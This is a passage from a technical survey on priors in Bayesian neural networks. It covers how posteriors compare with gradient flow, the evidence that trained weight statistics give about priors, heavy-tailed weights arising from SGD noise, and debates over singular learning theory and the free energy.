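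But algorithms may not find these solutions. For some teachers with weights of ±1, a standard sampler got stuck in worse solutions. With Gaussian weights, Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sometimes succeeded, but the time they needed grew exponentially with the input dimension. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, citing several studies where posterior calculations accurately predicted the behaviour of networks after a reasonable amount of training with exact gradients and small steps. These results can both hold, because the difficulty depends on the task and the amount of data.

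### Comparison with gradient descent

These posteriors reproduce several features of rich training. The kernels adapt to the labels, units specialize, and networks can learn structured functions from fewer examples than fixed-kernel methods need. The codes of van Meegen and Sompolinsky also resemble neural collapse, a pattern in trained classifiers where all examples of a class produce nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer and the class averages are equally far apart. In the sigmoid and ReLU posteriors, the average activations have this geometry, but individual activations vary.

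Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that training without noise also led to sparse or redundant codes. They suggest that researchers had not seen these codes before because few adjust weight decay to the size of the data set as their prior requires. If so, weight decay matters more than sampling for this aspect of feature learning.

The posterior's predictions can still differ from those of gradient flow. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* derives the final predictions of infinitely wide networks under mean-field scaling, both for the posterior and for gradient flow with weight decay. With squared error, both are kernel predictions with kernels that depend on the data. The posterior uses the kernel of the last hidden layer, while gradient flow uses the tangent kernel from the end of training.

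We can compare them in our linear example with a label of 2 and a noise variance of 1/(2N). The weight-decay coefficient is the one that corresponds to the same Gaussian prior:

| Method | Output on the training example | Mean squared hidden weight |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with hidden weights fixed at their prior values | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Full posterior | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay | 1.50 | 1.50 |

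Gradient flow finds the posterior mode. This mode collapses to zero under standard scaling but not under mean-field scaling. Even with mean-field scaling, the mode and the full posterior differ at infinite width.

The paper tested its formulas on networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, using 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. The predictions matched the trained networks well in both cases. In a further comparison on images of airplanes and cars, both adaptive kernels gave a lower test loss than the fixed ones when the training set was large. With few examples, the fixed kernels could do better, because feature learning overfitted.

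### The starting point still matters without decay

The formula for gradient flow fails if there is no weight decay, because the effect of the initial weights doesn't fade.

The result then differs from the posterior even when the initialization distribution is exactly the same as the prior. Take the linear example with mean-field scaling and a noiseless label of 2, and train both layers by gradient flow without decay, with the same learning rate and the same initial variance. If the initial variance is s₀², the mean squared hidden weight ends at √(s₀⁴ + 4):

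| Method | Mean squared hidden weight |
|---|---|
| Posterior with prior variance 1 | 2.56 |
| Gradient flow from variance 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Gradient flow from variance 1 | 2.24 |
| Gradient flow from variance 4 | 4.47 |

All four fit the label exactly. With an initial variance of 1, gradient flow starts from a draw from the prior, but its final hidden weights still differ from the posterior's. An initial variance of 4 doubles the final value. Mean-field scaling therefore lets the features change without making the initialization distribution a prior.

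## Weight statistics of trained networks as evidence for a prior

We can look for a prior by measuring the weights of trained networks. If the weights reliably follow a certain distribution, it might make a better prior than the usual Gaussian. Priors found this way have improved some Bayesian neural networks. But trained weights also reflect the data and the noise in SGD. In wide networks, moreover, a histogram of individual weights can look almost the same whatever the data were.

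### Measuring trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained networks with SGD and no weight decay, so that no penalty would influence the weights they measured. They used three architectures:

- a fully connected network with three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST
- a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, also trained on MNIST
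- a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10.

They first looked for heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. The weights in both MNIST networks had heavy tails, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. For the residual network, they fitted a Student's t distribution to each layer. Its tails become lighter, approaching those of a Gaussian, as a parameter called the degrees of freedom grows. The early layers had few degrees of freedom and therefore heavy tails, while the later layers were close to Gaussian.

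Fortuin and colleagues suggest that this happens because early filters respond to a small part of the image, with a few large weights inside that part and many near zero outside it. The heavy tails could then come from pooling weights whose distributions have different widths. Suppose 90% of the weights come from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and 10% from one with standard deviation 1. About 3.2% of the pooled weights then lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution, so a prior that gives every weight the same heavy tails would be wrong for this example.

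They then measured correlations among the nine weights of each 3 × 3 filter. Neighbouring weights were strongly correlated. In the MNIST network, distant weights were uncorrelated in the second layer and negatively correlated in the first. The residual network had spatial correlations in every layer, with stronger ones in later layers. In the first layer, correlations between neighbouring weights can arise because the gradient for a filter is a weighted sum of image patches. Neighbouring pixels in a patch tend to be similar, so neighbouring weights receive similar updates.

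Fortuin and colleagues found no correlations between channels, but their method could have missed them. Reordering a network's channels does not change the function it computes, so the same pattern can involve different channels in each training run.

### How the measured priors performed

To test these observations, Fortuin and colleagues sampled posteriors under independent Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t priors. For convolutional layers they also tried a Gaussian prior in which two weights in the same filter, d pixels apart, have correlation exp(−d). This is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3×3 filter. Their sampler was similar to that of Wenzel and colleagues. Each run lasted 2,700 epochs and produced 300 samples, of which they discarded the first 50.

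| Network | Data | Priors with the best predictions | Did lower temperatures help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Heavy-tailed | Only with the Gaussian prior |
| Convolutional | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian, slightly better with correlations | Only with the Gaussian priors |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Yes, especially with correlations |
| Fully connected | Small regression data sets | No clear winner | No |

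Choosing a prior that resembles the trained weights does not always improve predictions. The convolutional network's weights also had heavy tails, but heavy-tailed priors predicted about as well as Gaussian ones at the Bayesian temperature and worse at lower temperatures.

The heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error of fully connected networks, but even for these networks they did not always improve calibration, which was better on Fashion-MNIST and worse on MNIST. The regression results are less reliable because the sampler had not converged. A standard convergence diagnostic, which should be at most 1.01, was between about 1.5 and 2.5.

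The correlated prior can favour some functions even in a normalized layer, where changing the variance of an independent Gaussian has no effect. For two adjacent weights, it gives about 2.2 times more density to the direction where they are equal than to the one where they are opposite. In the residual network, its advantage was largest at low temperatures, so it strengthened the cold posterior effect. Without data augmentation, the effect almost disappeared, as Izmailov and colleagues had found.

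### When trained weights would reveal the prior

Bayes' rule tells us when the distribution of learned weights equals the prior. If we draw a data set from the model, then draw weights from the posterior for that data set, the weights follow the prior on average over data sets:

∫ p(w | D) p(D) dD = p(w).

Inferring a prior from weight statistics requires posterior samples from many tasks that are typical under that prior. SGD without weight decay instead returns a point estimate, usually for a single task.

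For example, suppose each task has one weight, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and one observation of that weight with noise variance 1. Over many tasks, posterior samples have variance 1, the same as the prior. Maximum-likelihood estimates have variance 2 because they include the noise, and MAP estimates have variance ½ because the prior shrinks them.

Fortuin and colleagues describe their procedure as an informal version of expectation maximization, which alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and fitting a new prior to them. If we repeated these steps with point estimates in the example, the fitted variance would fall from 2 to 0.89, 0.44 and 0.19, and eventually to zero. With posterior samples, it would converge to 1. Fortuin and colleagues did just one round and used the results only to choose the type of distribution, which limits the error from using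 point estimates.

In empirical Bayes, the data help to set the prior. The same data then update that prior, which can make the posterior overconfident. If we fit both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian prior to a single observation, the best fit puts the mean at the observation and the variance at zero, so the posterior has no uncertainty. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, found that deep models can overfit severely under a similar approach, which chooses many parameters by maximizing the evidence instead of inferring a posterior over them.

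A fair test therefore needs tasks that had no part in choosing the prior. The MNIST results do not qualify, because Fortuin and colleagues had measured the weights of networks trained on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST comes closer, and the heavy-tailed priors also reduced the error of fully connected networks on it. But both data sets consist of small, centred greyscale images, so success on either is weak evidence about very different tasks.

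### Priors from pretrained networks

We can also take a prior from a network trained on an earlier task. If the same weights explain both tasks, the posterior from the old task is the correct prior for the new one. If the tasks differ, that posterior is usually too narrow, and we have to widen it first. The prior is independent of the new data as long as the old training set doesn't contain the new examples.

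A Gaussian centred on pretrained weights also keeps information that a histogram discards. Shuffling all the weights within a layer leaves the histogram unchanged but usually destroys what the network has learned.

However, starting SGD from pretrained weights differs from centring a prior on them. Suppose pretraining leaves a weight at 2, and the new task has one observation of 1 with noise variance 1. A Gaussian prior centred on 2 with variance 1 gives a MAP estimate of 1.5. Gradient descent that starts at 2 ends at 1 without weight decay, and at 0.5 with ordinary weight decay of λ = 1. The starting value affects the final weights only in directions that the new data leave unconstrained, and only without weight decay.

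### Heavy tails from SGD noise

The heavy tails may come from the optimizer instead of a prior. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proves that SGD can produce heavy-tailed weights in linear regression even when all the data are Gaussian. If the prior is Gaussian and the noise variance is known, the posterior for this problem is also Gaussian, so the heavy tails come from SGD.

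With one weight, a random input a and a label y, each step is

w ← (1 − ηa²)w + ηay.

The factor in brackets usually shrinks w, but an unusually large input can make it less than −1, and |w| then grows. Several such inputs in a row compound the growth, so very large weights are much more common than under a Gaussian. For large t, the probability that |w| exceeds t falls in proportion to t^(−α), where the tail index α is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηa²|^α equals 1.

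If the inputs are standard Gaussians, α is about 4 at η = 0.38. At η = 2/3 it falls to 2, and the variance of w becomes infinite. With d inputs per example and batches of size b, the variance becomes infinite at

η = 2b/(d + b + 1).

For 100 inputs, this is 0.094 with batches of 5 and 0.33 with batches of 20.

*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) cites several derivations showing that, when SGD is approximated as a continuous process, the weights follow a distribution like Student's t. Fortuin and colleagues fitted this family to the weights of their residual network. For a single weight and a loss with curvature h, the paper estimates the tail index of ordinary SGD as 2b/(hη) − b, where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. The tail index corresponds to the degrees of freedom of the t distribution, so the fitted degrees of freedom could depend on batch size and learning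 rate, which a prior cannot do.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different learning rates η and batch sizes b. In each layer, the estimated tail index closely followed the ratio η/b. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the median tail index fell as η/b rose, although a few layers looked Gaussian at every setting. They estimated the index by treating all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one distribution, so a mixture of large and small weights could look heavy-tailed here as well.

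Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extend the theory to nonlinear models and other optimizers. They find that larger steps, smaller batches and more varied data generally give heavier tails. They also expect a stronger squared penalty to make the tails heavier, the opposite of what we would expect from a narrower Gaussian prior. But in the one-weight example at η = 2/3, a penalty of λ = 0.1 makes them lighter.

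SGD noise may still not explain Fortuin and colleagues' histograms. Hodgkinson and Mahoney note that the tails in linear regression can be light when inputs are bounded and steps are small enough. Pixel values are bounded, and Fortuin and colleagues reduced the learning rate to 0.0005 before measuring the MNIST networks. They used only one learning-rate schedule for these networks, so the histograms can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the measurement with several learning rates and batch sizes would help, because any change in the tails would have to come from the optimizer. The spatial correlations are harder to attribute to SGD noise, since they match the structure of images.

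### Why wide networks hide the data

Looking at one weight at a time may reveal little about what a network has learned, even with exact posterior samples. Kobialka and colleagues found that the distributions of individual weights in wide networks resemble the Gaussian prior, but the resemblance depends on the layer. In their largest experiments, they drew 10 million samples from 10,000 separate sampler runs, for a network with four hidden layers and a small regression data set. Weight distributions in the middle layers resembled the prior, but those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. Since each run supplied only 1,000 samples, the pooled distributions may also partly reflect where the runs started.

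A theorem by Kobialka and colleagues helps explain the difference between layers. It concerns ReLU networks without biases, whose weights all have prior variance s². In a layer with d weights, the sum of the squared weights divided by s² has a prior mean of d. They prove that conditioning on the data changes this mean by the same amount in every layer. If the change is an increase of 100, the mean squared weight doubles in a layer with 100 weights but rises by only 1% in a layer with 10,000.

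The change can also be tiny. In the earlier linear network with 100 units, a single observation raises the average slope from 0 to about 0.91 but lowers the mean squared weight by less than 0.1%. No histogram of the network's 200 weights could reveal this decrease, because their mean square varies by about 10% from one draw to the next. The observation mainly introduces a correlation of about 0.09 between each unit's two weights. This correlation is barely noticeable in one unit, but the effects of 100 units add up to the slope.

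Kobialka and colleagues' main theorem describes how a wide network can spread a narrow network's computation over more units. They start with the smallest-norm network that fits the data and replace each unit with k copies. They split the original unit's squared norm randomly among the copies, in shares that follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution and average 1/k. With 100 copies, each copy's weights are about a tenth as large as the original's, so the weights move closer to zero as the network gets wider.

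This theorem applies only near the solutions with the smallest norm, and typical posterior samples can be far from them, as in the network with 100 linear units. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not determine the full distribution of a weight. The earlier argument about flat directions seems a better explanation of why the weights resemble the prior.

If SGD sampled the posterior, histograms from the middle layers of a wide network would be a good way to find the prior. But SGD without weight decay leaves the weights close to their initial values along flat directions, so their histogram can resemble the initialization distribution whether or not that distribution acts as a prior. The heavy tails that Fortuin and colleagues found must have another source, since standard initializations are Gaussian or uniform.

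### Structure that a histogram misses

Studies of large vision and language models, cited by Hodgkinson and Mahoney, have also found that the singular values of trained weight matrices have a distribution with a power-law tail. Heavier tails tended to go with better generalization. Hodgkinson and Mahoney point out that such a distribution can come from heavy-tailed weights, strong correlations between weights, or both.

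Correlations between weights can change the spectrum while leaving the histogram almost unchanged. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 0.001 has a largest singular value of about 2. Adding a rank-1 matrix whose entries are all 0.005 or −0.005 raises the variance of the entries by only 2.5%, but it raises the largest singular value to about 5.2. A prior that treats the weights as independent would make such a matrix extremely improbable, whatever the shape of its tails.

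Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that SGD noise can give the weights heavy tails, but leave the shape of the spectrum as an open problem. Their explanation may also apply less well to language models, which are usually trained with Adam, because Hodgkinson and Mahoney expect Adam to prevent heavy tails in some cases. In the regression experiments of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, RMSProp, a related optimizer, gave nearly Gaussian weights at most settings.

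## How much the prior matters as data grow

In ordinary statistics, two people with different priors reach nearly the same conclusions once they have enough data. Singular learning theory shows that something similar happens in Bayesian neural networks with a fixed number of weights. As the number of examples grows, a fixed prior eventually matters much less than the loss and the geometry around its minima. Researchers disagree about whether real networks ever have enough examples for this to apply.

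### The free energy

The free energy is the negative logarithm of p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) p(w) dw.

We can also restrict the integral to one region of weight space. If we do this for two regions, the one with the lower F has the higher posterior probability.

Watanabe's main result is that, for large n,

F = nL₀ + c log n − (m − 1) log log n + R.

Here L₀ is the lowest loss, c is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. The remainder R stays bounded as n grows. The result assumes, among other things, that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.

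The logarithms come from how the prior probability of a near-best loss shrinks as "near" gets stricter. When ε is small, the prior probability of a loss within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^c (log 1/ε)^(m−1), as *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) explains in its summary of the theory. With n examples, the posterior barely distinguishes between losses that differ by less than 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL₀) times this probability at ε = 1/n, and its negative logarithm gives the formula.

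In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet considers a network with ten weights whose loss near a minimum is a sum of eight squares. The other two weights can change without affecting the loss there, and c is half the number of squares, or 4.

A prior that is smooth and positive at the best weights affects only R. If two priors differ by at most a factor of 10 near those weights, the same bound holds for the volumes and therefore for the integrals, so F changes by at most log 10, or about 2.3. By comparison, with c = 4, the term c log n is about 28 at n = 1,000 and 55 at n = 1,000,000.

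The prior can still affect when the posterior switches from one solution to another. Suppose solution A has c = 4 and solution B has c = 5, but A's loss is higher by 0.01. If the remaining terms are equal, the posterior favours A up to about 650 examples and B after that. A prior that favours A by 1,000 to 1 delays the switch to about 1,400 examples. Murfet notes that the lower-order terms are not known in general, so the theory alone can't guarantee that such switches occur in a real network.

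### Priors that change the learning coefficient

The argument fails if the prior density is zero or infinite at the best weights. Take the loss a²b², which is zero along two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below ε is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

A uniform prior on this square therefore gives c = ½ and m = 2. A single line would also give c = ½, but with m = 1, so the logarithm comes from the crossing.

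Suppose that the prior density behaves as |a|^s |b|^s near zero, with s greater than −1. If we use |a|^(1+s) and |b|^(1+s) as new coordinates, the prior becomes uniform again, but √ε becomes ε^((1+s)/2). The learning coefficient c is now (1 + s)/2. It doubles to 1 when s = 1, where the prior density is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and falls to ¼ when s = −½, where the density is infinite on them.

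A prior can raise c only if it vanishes at all the best weights. A density proportional to a² + b² is zero only at the crossing, so c stays at ½ and m falls to 1. Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t priors are positive and finite at every weight setting, so switching between them changes neither c nor m in this example. A uniform prior on a box that excludes the best weights has a larger effect, because it raises L₀ and no amount of data can correct that.

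### Weight decay that keeps up with the data

Weight decay with a fixed coefficient is a more common exception, because its implied prior variance, 1/(nλ), shrinks as the data set grows.

For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² is smallest everywhere on the curve ab = 1. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the learning coefficient c is ½, because only movement across the curve changes the loss. If we add the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), with λ between 0 and 1, only two minima remain, a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). At these minima, the penalized loss has curvature 2 − 2λ across the original curve and 2λ along it. Movement in either direction now changes the loss, so the learning coefficient is 1.

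The change happens when nλ is around 1. For small λ, the posterior density of log a along the positive half of the curve is proportional to

exp(−nλ cosh(2 log a)).

When nλ is much less than 1, the weights spread far along the curve. When nλ is much greater than 1, they stay close to a = b. The table shows the factor by which a changes when log a moves by one standard deviation, for λ = 0.0005:

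| Examples n | nλ | Variation in a |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | Factor of 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 25 | Factor of 1.1 |
| 5,000,000 | 2,500 | Factor of 1.01 |

A fixed prior with variance 1 would give a factor of about 1.5 in every row.

Fixed decay also affects the leading term of the free energy. The lowest penalized loss is about λ, so the penalty adds about nλ to F. The product ab settles at 1 − λ regardless of the number of examples. The normalizing constant of the implied Gaussian subtracts log n from F, but it is the same for every weight setting, so it does not affect the posterior.

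Each active hidden unit in a ReLU network can similarly exchange scale between its input and output weights. Fixed decay removes that freedom, which typically adds ½ to c for every such unit.

### A bounded term can be enormous

R stays bounded as n grows, but the bound can depend on the number of weights. For example, two solutions in a network with 33 million weights might have the same loss but mean squared weights of 0.0010 and 0.0011. Under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance 0.001, their log densities differ by 1.65 million.

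Suppose the solution with larger weights has a learning coefficient 1,000 lower. At a billion examples, this gives it a free-energy advantage of only about 21,000. If nothing else differed, it would overtake the other solution at about 10^717 examples. The comparison is crude because R also includes volumes, which can offset a difference in density. But it shows that the prior can dominate at any realistic n even though it disappears from the leading terms.

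Measured learning coefficients can be very small compared with the number of weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated c = 39.3 for TinyStories-33M, a small language model with about 33 million weights. At a billion examples, c log n would be about 800, while changing the prior's log density by 0.0001 per weight would change its total by 3,300. The estimate of c is rough because it came from a single chain of 400 samples that a strong penalty kept close to the trained weights.

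### Losses that are only nearly singular

The posterior can also concentrate slowly in very small models. For weights a and b, the loss a²b² is zero on the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. For large n, the posterior favours the area around their crossing point over the rest of the lines. With the uniform prior, the probability that both weights are within 0.1 of zero is about 42% at a million examples and 69% at a trillion.

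Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives a loss, the smaller of |a| and |b|, for which this concentration never happens. It has the same two lines of best weights, but the low-loss region is equally thick all along them. The probability of being within 0.1 of the crossing is about 10% however large n is. This loss is not analytic, and neither are the losses of ReLU networks. Skalse accepts that smooth activation functions can approximate ReLU, but doubts that the limit of infinite data is reliable under this approximation.

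In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem and even the assumption that learning is Bayesian, but argues that networks have too many weights for the limit to describe them. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

The theorem also requires exact singularities, and a small change to the loss can remove them. For example, the loss a⁴ has c = ¼, but adding 0.001a² raises c to ½. The two losses have nearly the same free energy until n reaches about a million, so for smaller n, ¼ is the more useful value even for the second loss.

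Vaintrob's main example is a linear network that multiplies two matrices to approximate a target matrix. If some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the others are well above zero, the theory predicts the free energy when n is large enough. But in trained networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the ith value proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). At an exponent of −0.4, the 200th value is 76% of the 100th, so there is no clear cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero anyway gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

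He also cites a mean-field calculation for networks that learn modular addition, in which the free energy comes mainly from the distribution of weights across many neurons, not from the region around one singularity. He still values many experiments by singular learning theorists, but thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, which don't depend on the singular approximation.

Murfet has responded to a similar worry about infinite data by saying that whether the limit is valid is an empirical question. In the discussion of Skalse's post, he said that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model. On AXRP, he described language models with about three million weights whose training went through four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. He acknowledged that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD was not rigorous and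 that the relevance to very large models was unclear. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they do not answer Vaintrob's objection, because a network can learn in stages without a singularity causing them.

### Does the theory explain generalization?

Skalse argues that even if the limit applied, it would not explain why neural networks generalize. How a Bayesian model generalizes depends on its prior over the weights and on the map from weights to functions, and in his view singular learning theory abstracts away from both. The theory proves that a model will predict well relative to its own implicit prior, which helps only if that prior suits the problems we face.

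His example is a model with 15 weights that computes the polynomial

θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Given the single data point (1, 1), most people would choose the constant function 1. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because setting the other four coefficients to zero leaves many weights free.

The preference is weaker than he suggests. With only that data point, θ₁ enters the fit linearly, so the solutions form a smooth surface and c = ½ for all of them. With enough different inputs to determine every coefficient, c is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or 1, but the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function. This still favours x⁴ by a factor of (log n)⁴, or about 36,000 at a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

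The example therefore supports Skalse's conclusion that a parametrization can favour functions that people consider complicated. It also shows that the map from weights to functions is part of the theory, since c and m depend on it. But the theory does not explain why the maps of neural networks suit real data.

Murfet largely agreed. He separated the question of how a model with surplus weights can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought the theory came close to answering the former, apart from doubts about infinite data and SGD, but was far from answering the latter. It does restate the problem, because a network drawn from the posterior has an expected error of about

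L₀ + (c + ν)/n,

where ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from Watanabe's theory. We then have to explain why c and ν are small for neural networks on natural data.

He also distinguished c from the length of a function's shortest description. Halving the distance from the best loss multiplies the volume of suitable weights by about 2^(−c), so c is the number of extra bits needed to improve an almost correct solution by that much. A function can have a short description and still need many bits to refine in a particular network.

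Skalse accepted that the restatement was useful and later added a note to his post saying that Murfet had clarified his point very well. They still disagreed about where to look for an explanation. Skalse prefers to study the map from weights to functions directly, relying on the simplicity bias of random networks and on SGD's resemblance to posterior sampling. He assumes that this resemblance is close enough, but the earlier results with random labels call that into question.

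### A posterior corrected for accessibility

The free-energy formula describes a posterior, not SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to connect the two by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material, with low-loss regions as the pores. They conclude that SGD settles, within one region, into the distribution

p_SGD(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T), where T = ξ^(2 − 2c/d).

T acts as a temperature if we set the strength of the gradient to 1. The length ξ is the scale over which the motion of the weights is averaged. The spectral dimension d measures how quickly SGD spreads, because the volume it has visited by time t grows as t^(d/2).

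Raising this distribution to the power nT gives the likelihood, up to a constant, so

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p_SGD(w)^(nT).

The formula holds for any prior p(w), because Hennick and De Baerdemacker multiply by the prior only at the end. SGD's distribution doesn't contain that factor. Within a region, it has the form of a tempered posterior with a flat prior. With weight decay, the flat prior becomes a Gaussian with variance T/λ, as in Langevin dynamics.

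How easily SGD can reach a region of parameter space plays the role of the prior in determining which regions its solutions fall in. SGD can't realistically reach some regions that have substantial posterior probability, so its solutions concentrate in the others. This accessibility depends on the loss and the training procedure, so unlike a prior, it isn't a distribution that anyone could fix before seeing the data.

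The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a bounded weight space and a T that is constant within each region. It also assumes that SGD reaches a steady state. In their published abstract (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD and add "if it exists" after mentioning the steady state.

Replacing SGD's direction-dependent noise with a single number is the least convincing step. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that the error from this replacement goes to zero as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the noise goes to zero at the same rate, so the error need not shrink relative to the noise. For example, if nearly all the noise lies in a few steep directions, that remains true at a tiny learning rate.

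The formula for T also depends on the units of length. If c rises from d to 2d, T rises from 1 to 4 when ξ = 0.5, but falls from 1 to ¼ when ξ = 2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe diffusion as faster where c is small. That requires ξ to be greater than 1, but they use ξ = 0.5 in their comparison with the posterior.

In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model, the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to t^(d/(2c)). The exponent was 0.33 for a language model with a million weights, so a thousand times as many steps would move the weights about 10 times as far, compared with 32 times for ordinary random motion. Power laws fitted the measurements well, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the same fits, so the good fit supports the power law but doesn't test the role of c.

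To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained 500 small networks on an artificial data set of 512 points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than approximate posterior sampling did. After the accessibility correction, the two distributions over clusters almost matched, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ by how well the theory fitted SGD's solutions. They also started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and learning coefficient, so it could easily have missed regions that SGD never reached, where the correction should matter most.
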